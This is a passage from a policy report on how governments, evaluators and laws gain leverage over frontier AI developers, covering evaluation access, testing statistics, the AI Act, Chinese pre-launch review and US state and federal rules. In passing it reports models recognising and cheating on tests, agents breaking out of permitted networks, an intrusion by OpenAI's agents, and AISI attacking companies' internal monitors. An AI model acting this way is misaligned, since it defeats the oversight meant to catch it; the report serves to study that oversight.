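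On the 0–3 scale, the AI Office scores 2 for formal power over model information, because its right to demand information is binding but how far that right covers unreleased models is disputed. It scores 1 for demonstrated use, because it has sent one known round of requests and outsiders can't yet tell what they achieved. Evidence that a company had handed over something it previously refused to provide would justify a 2. CAISI scores 1 for formal power and 2 for demonstrated use, because developers can refuse its requests but have repeatedly shown it unreleased models. California scores 2 for formal power, because its requirements bind developers but let them write most of the account themselves. Its demonstrated use is rated "unknown" because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 2027.

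## Evaluation: who can test models, how deeply and on whose terms

An evaluator that can run a model doesn't have to rely on the developer's description of it. But "access" can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a full copy of the weights, which supports far more conclusions. To rate an institution on evaluation, you need to know what kind of access it gets, when, and who can take it away.

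### Five levels of access

The levels run roughly from what developers give most readily to what they guard most closely.

1. *Ordinary queries.* The tester sends prompts to the product that customers use. If the model helps to plan an attack, the tester has proved that a customer could get that help. If it refuses, the tester knows only that those prompts didn't work.
2. *Queries with safeguards off.* The developer supplies a version without the filters and refusals that protect the public product. The tester can measure what the model is able to do, which matters if someone later gets round the safeguards. This version says nothing about how good the safeguards are, so a full evaluation needs the public one too.
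3. *Permission to retrain the model.* The tester trains the model further on examples of its own, which is called *fine-tuning*. This helps to show whether a dangerous ability is missing or only suppressed, and how cheaply someone could bring it back.
4. *Internal documents and staff.* The tester reads training records and unpublished results and questions the people who produced them. It can then judge whether the developer's own tests were sound, whether customers will get the version it tested, and how the company uses the model internally.
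5. *The weights.* The tester runs its own copy. It can examine the model's internal activity, calculate which inputs are likely to defeat the safeguards instead of guessing, and work without the developer watching.

A higher level doesn't always include the lower ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, retrain it and study its internals without seeing a document from the company that made it.

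*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against relying on queries, which were then the usual basis for outside audits. It argues that auditors with access to a model's weights can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model's behaviour better and fine-tune it, and that documents about how the developer built the model help auditors decide what to test. It also argues that developers can limit the risk of leaks, for example by letting auditors work on the company's premises.

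Government testers have since moved beyond ordinary queries. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built as a hard target for AI hackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI tested the models with safeguards disabled, so the results show what they can do but not what a customer could make them do. OpenAI replied that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter protections against risky cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Even if that is true, AISI's finding may be no less worrying, because protections can fail.

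AISI has also tested systems around the models. According to AISI, its July 2026 publications include lessons from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors. That work required more access than a customer account provides.

An evaluator could hold a model's weights and still provide little assurance, for example if it had only a week and the company had chosen which version to hand over. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of developers. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones, and describes the top two as not yet feasible.

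### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an AI agent breaks out of its permitted network during a long task. It runs the task *n* times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about 10% after 30 runs without a failure, and below about 1% after 300.

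Testing agents on long tasks is expensive. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Zero Energy measures hacking ability, not break-outs, but its cost is realistic for a long agent test. The table assumes the median time and cost for every run.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time, one run after another | Cost of running the model |
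|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 19 days | $5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 6 months | $50,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 years | $504,000 |

An evaluator can save time by running several copies of the test at once, if it has the computers and staff to maintain them. With ten copies and two weeks before release, it could finish about 218 runs, which would bound the failure rate at 1.4%. That may be far too high, since at that rate a million such tasks run by customers would lead to 14,000 break-outs. The true rate could also be zero, but two weeks of testing couldn't show that.

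A single failure changes the calculation. With one failure in 300 runs, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and the evaluator also knows that the failure can happen. It takes far less work to prove that a model can do something dangerous than to certify that it almost never will. Small samples are weak evidence of inability too. If a model failed a hacking test ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. (The 3/*n* rule gives 30% here, because it is less accurate for small samples.)

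The arithmetic also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. The second assumption fails if models behave differently under test, which they can do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI studies whether models recognise when they are being tested, and in July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model can spot a test, repeating that test 1,000 times may add almost no evidence about how the model behaves in real use. Retraining the model or examining its internal activity might add more, which is a reason to prefer deeper access over more runs.

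Evaluators make mistakes as well. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy gave the models an easier path to protected systems than AISI had intended. AISI itself disclosed the error and noted that the network had no human defenders. A reader who saw only the success rate would have overestimated the ability the models had demonstrated.

### Four arrangements for getting access

AISI, CAISI, the AI Office and independent evaluators such as METR all test frontier models, on very different terms.

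| | AISI | CAISI | AI Office | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Article 92 of the AI Act, with fines for refusal | Contracts or informal agreements |
| Timing | Usually before release | Before and after release | After release; earlier access is disputed | Whenever the developer agrees |
| Depth | Safeguards off, and some internal systems | Safeguards often reduced or off | Up to the weights and source code | Varies, sometimes including internal records |
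| Right to publish | Publishes often, on confidential terms | In doubt since June 2026 | Limited by business secrecy | Depends on the agreement |
| Power to delay a release | None | None of its own | None under Article 92 | None |

Most of AISI's agreements are private, although it has announced a new memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. Such memoranda record both sides' intentions and usually aren't binding, but they have still given AISI early access to important models. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

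AISI also publishes findings that developers may not like. For example, it wrote about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This shows that AISI can publish criticism, but it doesn't show whether a developer can ask for changes first. AISI can also have influence without publishing. TRT Haber reports that AISI gave the prime minister the Zero Energy results before he spoke publicly about keeping control of AI.

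In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024, and a spokesperson said their partnerships continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Its reviews do not block releases but could influence how and when companies release a model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

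CAISI may have lost some of its freedom to publish soon afterwards. Gizmodo, relying on a Wall Street Journal report, wrote in June that CAISI would probably keep evaluating models for the government but might not be able to share the findings with the public. Some officials also thought a new executive order gave CAISI's work to another group. The Journal did not name its sources, and neither the White House nor CAISI immediately answered Gizmodo's questions. If the report is right, American evaluations could continue at the same depth while outsiders learn much less from them.

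Other American offices have delayed releases. In June two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relies on one unnamed source, calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic the same month. KEYT reports that companies were confused about which agency was in charge.

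The White House then drew up its own review process. The June executive order asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models 30 days before release. A draft framework existed by August, but the White House planned to show it only to companies that might take part, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check what a developer must do to pass, or whether CAISI's results determine the outcome. Constantin notes that a White House official insisted the government did not approve releases. But a company that has seen a competitor's models blocked may not feel free to refuse a request.

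The AI Office is the only one of the four with a legal right to test a model. Article 92 lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the documents it obtained under Article 91 are not enough. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. Before any evaluation, the office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can fine a provider that refuses access.

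These conditions make Article 92 a poor basis for routine testing before every launch. The office needs a reason to evaluate a particular model, and its authority over unreleased models is disputed. Article 92 also gives it no power to block a model's release, though the Commission has separate powers to restrict a model already on the market. But an evaluator acting for the Commission could examine a model more deeply than any voluntary agreement is publicly known to allow, because the Commission can demand the weights.

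Independent evaluators depend on what each developer agrees to. For its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR received some of the model's reasoning traces (the text a model produces while working towards an answer) and information about its training. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. The report could still be accurate, but readers can't know whether METR could have published a much less favourable one. METR has since been able to investigate the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

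In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period, so it could follow a model through training and internal use instead of testing it only shortly before launch. But a pledge doesn't give any particular evaluator a right of access. Better evidence of access would be a signed agreement that names the evaluator and specifies what it may see, what it may publish and who can dismiss it.

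The ratings for evaluation below use the 0–3 scale and leave capacity aside, since it needs evidence on staff and money.

| Body | Formal power | Demonstrated use | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| CAISI | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Office | 2 | Unknown | 2 |
| METR | 1 | 2 | 1 |

CAISI scores only 1 for durability because each developer can end its own agreement, although doing so would snub the developer's home government. The AI Office's demonstrated use is unknown because the office could evaluate a model without announcing it. It scores 2 for durability because a dispute with a company would not remove its rights. But if the US government told American developers not to comply, the office might collect fines without ever getting the model. The pledges on embedded evaluators do not raise METR's rating. On their own they would score 0 for formal power because they give no named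 body any rights.

### The 17-day interruption

By the time the White House request to hold back new models became public, AISI had already missed testing one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September. After the Financial Times reported the missed test in early September, British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies, according to IT Pro. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before.

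Politico reported the request on 24 September. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives more of Politico's account. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The senior official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

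A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. In its public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, and said that AISI continued to work closely with Washington and both companies, according to Business Standard. The evidence for the request comes from two or three unnamed people, depending on whether Politico's "person familiar with the matter" is the official who spoke to Bloomberg. They include officials from both governments, so the request was very probably made, but its wording and date are unknown.

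The senior official's remark about existing policy makes it more plausible that the US government was also behind the decision on Mythos 5.1, three weeks earlier. But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. American agencies may have already finished testing that model, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official suggested. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

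The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Reuters asked Trump's spokespeople and both companies about this and received no immediate response, according to Rozen, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the UK had been working with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough, NDTV Profit reports. In these reports, a named British minister confirms the outcome but no named American official does.

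The figure of 17 days matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The interruption may have been longer or shorter, because nobody has said publicly when the White House made or withdrew its request. If the interruption began with Mythos 5.1, it lasted almost six weeks.

In December, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. This is better evidence that access returned than Narayan's confidence that tests would happen, because it documents a test. It covers only OpenAI, so AISI's access to Anthropic's next models needs separate evidence. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI plans to run Zero Energy on other companies' models, but AISI could do that after their release.

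### Should governments compel access?

The simplest argument for voluntary access is speed. An institute can agree a new kind of test with a developer in weeks, while a legislature may need years to write a law that is out of date when it takes effect. AISI spent five months designing and building the Zero Energy test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A statute that required that test would already need amending. But a legislature can instead create a right of access and leave the choice of tests to the institute, much as Article 92 does.

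Supporters of voluntary access also expect companies to be more candid with a body that can't punish them. An engineer may show a fellow researcher a model's worst behaviour but let a lawyer answer a regulator. This argument has some merit, since AISI could hardly have attacked companies' internal monitors without their help. However, an institute that relies on companies' goodwill has a reason to protect it. AISI published its findings on Mythos 5 and then did not receive Mythos 5.1. Nothing in the reporting connects the two, but an institute in that position might reasonably worry that it will lose access after its next critical report. A legal right to access would remove some of that worry.

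In-depth testing is harder to compel than access. A provider could obey an order by handing over the weights with poor instructions and no help, and the evaluator might spend a two-week evaluation just getting the model to run. A cooperative developer can prepare a version without safeguards and explain how to get the best performance from it. The threat of a fine helps only if the evaluator can show that the provider obstructed the testing. The need for cooperation is probably the best argument for keeping voluntary agreements even where a legal power exists.

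One argument for legally requiring developers to let AISI test their models is that its current access may not last. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI needs to prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers. A British legal right to test would help if a company didn't want to be tested, but it would help less if the US government objected, because a developer given conflicting demands by two governments would probably obey its own.

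Voluntary testing also treats competitors unequally. A developer that cooperates spends staff time on the tests and risks bad publicity, while one that refuses avoids both. The American review process covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), so developers of open-weight models would escape it even though they can't withdraw a model after release. Mandatory testing doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because a law has to define which models it covers, and a government has little hold over a foreign developer with no business in its territory.

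The value of compulsory access depends on what the test is for. Voluntary access has the better record so far for helping governments learn what new models can do, and it has produced most of the important public findings. But it is not enough when a test is used to decide whether a model may be released, because a developer that expects to fail can decline to take part.

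## Rules: who can write binding ones, and who can override them

A test can't determine whether a developer may release a model until someone has set a rule for what counts as failing. Legislatures, agencies, standards bodies, customers and developers themselves all write such rules. The table lists them roughly from hardest to easiest for a developer to escape.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who can change it, and how fast | How a developer can escape it |
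|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | The legislature, usually in months or years; a court can strike it down | Leave the territory or stay below the law's thresholds |
| Regulation | An agency, under a statute | The agency, usually in months | The same, or persuade a court that the agency exceeded its powers |
| Licence condition | The agency that issues the licence | The agency, sometimes in days | Do without the licence |
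| Code of practice | Officials, experts and companies | Its drafters, usually in months | Decline to sign, and comply with any underlying law in another way |
| Technical standard | A standards body, often with company engineers | The standards body, often in years | Ignore it, unless a law or customer requires it |
| Purchasing condition | The buyer | The buyer, at the next contract | Give up the sale |
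| Voluntary accord | Governments and companies | Any party, at once | Withdraw, or quietly stop complying |
| Company policy | The developer | The developer, at once | Rewrite it |

The order is approximate because a stronger kind of rule can give force to a weaker one. For example, a technical standard is optional until a regulator uses it to judge compliance. A large customer's contract terms may also matter more to a developer than a small country's statute.

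A rule can also bind a developer tightly and still be easy for a politician to revoke. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Seventeen months later he ordered a voluntary review of new models, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Comparing rules therefore requires knowing both how a developer could avoid each one and who could revoke it.

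### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act fall on providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It can also argue that the model is safer than its size suggests. The Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk too.

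The Commission can change the threshold through a *delegated act*, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the member states) objects within a set period, normally three months. This lets the Commission change which companies carry the heaviest duties without a new law, but changing the duties requires an amendment to the Act.

The Commission is also solely responsible for enforcing the rules on models, while national authorities enforce most of those on AI systems, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. That is a poor sign for enforcement of the rules on AI systems, but it is little evidence of how well the rules on frontier models will be enforced.

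The Act describes the duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework that sets out which risks it would accept, and to assess at least the risks of cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also agrees to send the AI Office a report on each new model around the time of release. The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries.

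Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Meta refused to sign the code but still has to carry out the Act's duties. It must show the AI Office that its own methods are adequate, whereas a signatory can point to the code. A signatory that withdrew would be in the same position as Meta. If the code proved inadequate, the Commission could replace it with binding common rules.

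The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, shows how quickly EU law can change. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The package extended the AI Office's remit from models to many products built on them. As Marcelin describes the proposal, the office would supervise systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large platforms and search engines.

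The same package postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Many of them had been due to apply on 2 August 2026, less than a week after the package took effect. The duties on model providers were already in force and remained so. A rule that has not started to apply is easier to remove than one that companies already follow, because the legislature loses little by delaying it.

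### Review before release in China

The EU lets a provider release a model and answer questions afterwards. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), reviews public AI services before launch, using a four-step procedure. The main rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in 2023.

1. The company assesses its own service against a national standard. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.
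2. The company files this assessment with the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office examines the file, may try out the service, and passes the application to the national CAC.
4. If the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public register, and the company can launch.

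Developers must also file details of their algorithms with the CAC under a separate 2022 rule. A company that builds a product on somebody else's registered model can usually follow a shorter local procedure.

The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so it does use this power. The number doesn't show how many applications it rejected or sent back for changes. The Chinese standard mostly covers what a service might say, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so the procedure doesn't closely resemble an AISI safety test. A model could give acceptable answers to all 2,000 questions and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

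The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt research and internal use, where several of the worst incidents with American agents began. Because they regulate services, they may not apply to a company that only publishes a model's weights for others to download. Within those limits, a company needs the CAC's acceptance before it can serve the Chinese public. Neither the AI Office nor CAISI has this power. The CAC and its partner agencies can also rewrite the measures without a legislative vote.

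### What American states require

The US has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI, and some states have written their own laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

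These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it, including a summary of their risk assessments. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

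SB 53 mostly binds developers to rules they write in their own frameworks. California can require Anthropic to explain when it considers a model too dangerous to release, and can act if Anthropic breaks its own policy, but the law doesn't set the threshold for what is too dangerous.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A large company could satisfy both states with one framework, but will need to meet New York's reporting deadline.

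SB 53 leaves open who should check AI developers, and two California bills from 2025 addressed that question. The original version of SB 813 proposed letting the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and giving certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct. If both ideas worked, California would have private rule-makers and a way to discipline bad auditors. But legislators often rewrite bills heavily before the final vote, so a rating must be based on the final text and the governor's decision.

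The same is true of Illinois's SB 315. Before comparing it with the laws in California and New York, a rater should check its thresholds for computing power and revenue, when each duty starts, and any clause that defers to federal law. An audit requirement that starts a year after the rest of the law shouldn't count as if it applied today.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

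The main federal text is a one-page promise called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

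Each signatory agreed to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. The companies also agreed to stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", isn't legally enforceable, and it is too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. One company could hire a demanding evaluator for six months and another a friendly one for a week, and both could claim to have complied. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree standards, which may eventually become law. Until they do, the accord's main effect is to give critics a text to cite. A company that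 falsely advertised its compliance might also face action under consumer-protection law.

Pre-release review under the June executive order is voluntary too. The order provides for 30 days with each new model, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). They report to Trump and his chief of staff. None of the named members is from the Commerce Department, where CAISI does its testing.

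According to the announcement quoted in Hindustan Times, the Force is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. The quoted text doesn't give it power to write rules for developers. Its members keep the powers of their own agencies, so the FTC's chairman can still pursue a company through the FTC. The Force's 120-day report, due in early 2027, should show whether it wants a role beyond coordination. Congress or an agency with legal authority would still have to turn any recommendation into a binding rule.

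Some of these bodies have similar names and are easy to confuse. The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department also has an older AI Litigation Task Force, which was set up to sue US states.

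### Attempts to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president can't make federal law alone. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As of early December 2026, Congress still had not passed a law overriding state AI laws.

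The administration has tried other methods. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form the litigation task force and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement that federal law already overrides state laws such as Colorado's where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, replied that the FTC has no such authority. EPIC has a good case that neither the order nor the draft statement can override state law by itself, because neither is a statute. Courts decide whether an existing federal law conflicts with a particular state law.

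However, the federal government can change state rules without winning in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker one in May, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may not have been the reason, since the original law already had many opponents in Colorado.

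Utah is a clearer example of federal pressure. In February the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill with much in common with SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a house committee without dissent but died in the senate. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a sitting senator in a primary and plans to bring the bill back in the coming session, after a year's delay.

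Congress could override state AI laws. In June, House members circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, which included a three-year freeze on some of these laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's wording could override three state laws on frontier developers. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze.

The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill, has more support. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would require audits and incident reports. It originally barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their freedom to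 set purchasing conditions.

The bill would also constrain federal offices. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), this would be the "exclusive means" for any federal body to restrict a model on those grounds. At least on paper, White House offices could no longer rely on informal requests in such cases.

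In November Trahan proposed turning the ban on state rules into a minimum standard, or *floor*, which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that she has not published the full text and that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Courts would also find it difficult to apply a floor to a state law that is stronger in one respect and weaker in another, such as one that demands incident reports sooner than Congress does but requires no audits.

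Supporters of a single national standard say that a patchwork of state laws will burden companies. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* makes this argument. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said the cost falls hardest on small businesses. The complaint is reasonable for state AI laws in general, of which his association counted 131 in 2025 alone, but much weaker against SB 53, which reserves most of its duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. Fiefia objects to the length of a freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

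The Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. They would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and two-thirds of both houses to override Trump's veto. A bill that overrides strong state laws therefore needs Democratic votes, while one that protects them needs some Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. SB 53 will probably survive 2027, but a compromise that trades state powers for federal audits could end parts of it.

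### Rules that developers write for themselves

Much of the detail in these rules comes from the developers. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks within months. Each lists dangerous abilities to watch for, such as helping with biological weapons, and the safeguards the company will put in place if a model acquires those abilities.

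Such a framework binds only the company that wrote it, and the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, and under the new version it would not necessarily pause if competitors were close behind. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it promises regular risk reports and a public roadmap for its safety work.

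Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might not make anyone safer. If it stopped and less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do research on the most capable models. It also argued that the science of measuring dangerous abilities was too uncertain to give clear answers at each threshold, and that governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped would bind everyone.

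Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when competition makes it hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told Time that he understood the change but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The critics have a point, but Anthropic is probably also right that a lone pause would do little to slow its rivals. If so, the 2023 commitment was never a dependable safeguard, and policymakers who treated it as one were mistaken.

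State law now makes such changes harder to hide. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also follow whichever version is in effect, though it can still lower its own standards by changing the framework.

### Who could remove the rule within a year, and by what act?

The quickest test of leverage over rules is to ask who can override them. A rule that a company can change by publishing a new document reflects the company's current intentions, but a developer has to plan for a rule that would take a parliamentary vote to remove. The table uses this test to rate each rule-maker's leverage over frontier developers on the 0–3 scale, leaving capacity aside.

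| Rule-maker and rule | Who could remove the rule within a year, and how | Formal power | Demonstrated use | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU legislators: AI Act | The Parliament and Council, by amending the Act on a proposal from the Commission | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| California: SB 53 | The state legislature, by repeal; Congress, by a statute that overrides it; a court, by striking it down | 2 | 2 | 2 |
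| CAC: review before launch | The CAC and its partner agencies, by issuing new measures | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| White House: the accord | Any signatory, by withdrawing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic: its safety framework | Anthropic, by publishing a new version | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Anthropic gets 0 for formal power because its framework doesn't bind any other company. It gets 1 for demonstrated use because other developers copied the idea. The EU's 3 for durability is the most debatable rating, because the Omnibus shows that EU legislators can amend the Act within a year. But no developer or foreign government can weaken the Act without those legislators' agreement. California gets 2 for durability because Congress can override the state's rules.

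The table omits New York's RAISE Act because, in the first week of December 2026, it is signed but its main duties don't start until 1 January. It would score 2 for formal power, with a note of the starting date, and 0 for demonstrated use. A legislature could weaken it more easily before that date than after.

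## Enforcement: who can penalise a developer or stop a model

A developer that breaks a rule might get a private warning, a fine or an order to withdraw its model. Severe sanctions matter even when no regulator uses them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should usually try persuasion first, and that persuasion works because companies know harsher sanctions could follow. They pictured sanctions as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with advice or a warning, and very few reach the top, where the company loses its licence.

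Regulators need milder measures as well as severe sanctions. A regulator whose only sanction would ruin a company will almost never use it, and companies will notice. Having milder options makes each threat believable, and a company that fixes the problem can expect gentler treatment again.

This reasoning partly suits frontier AI, because a handful of developers deal with the same regulators repeatedly. It works badly when the first mistake can't be undone. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model and the regulator starts with a warning, the regulator can't escalate to an effective recall later.

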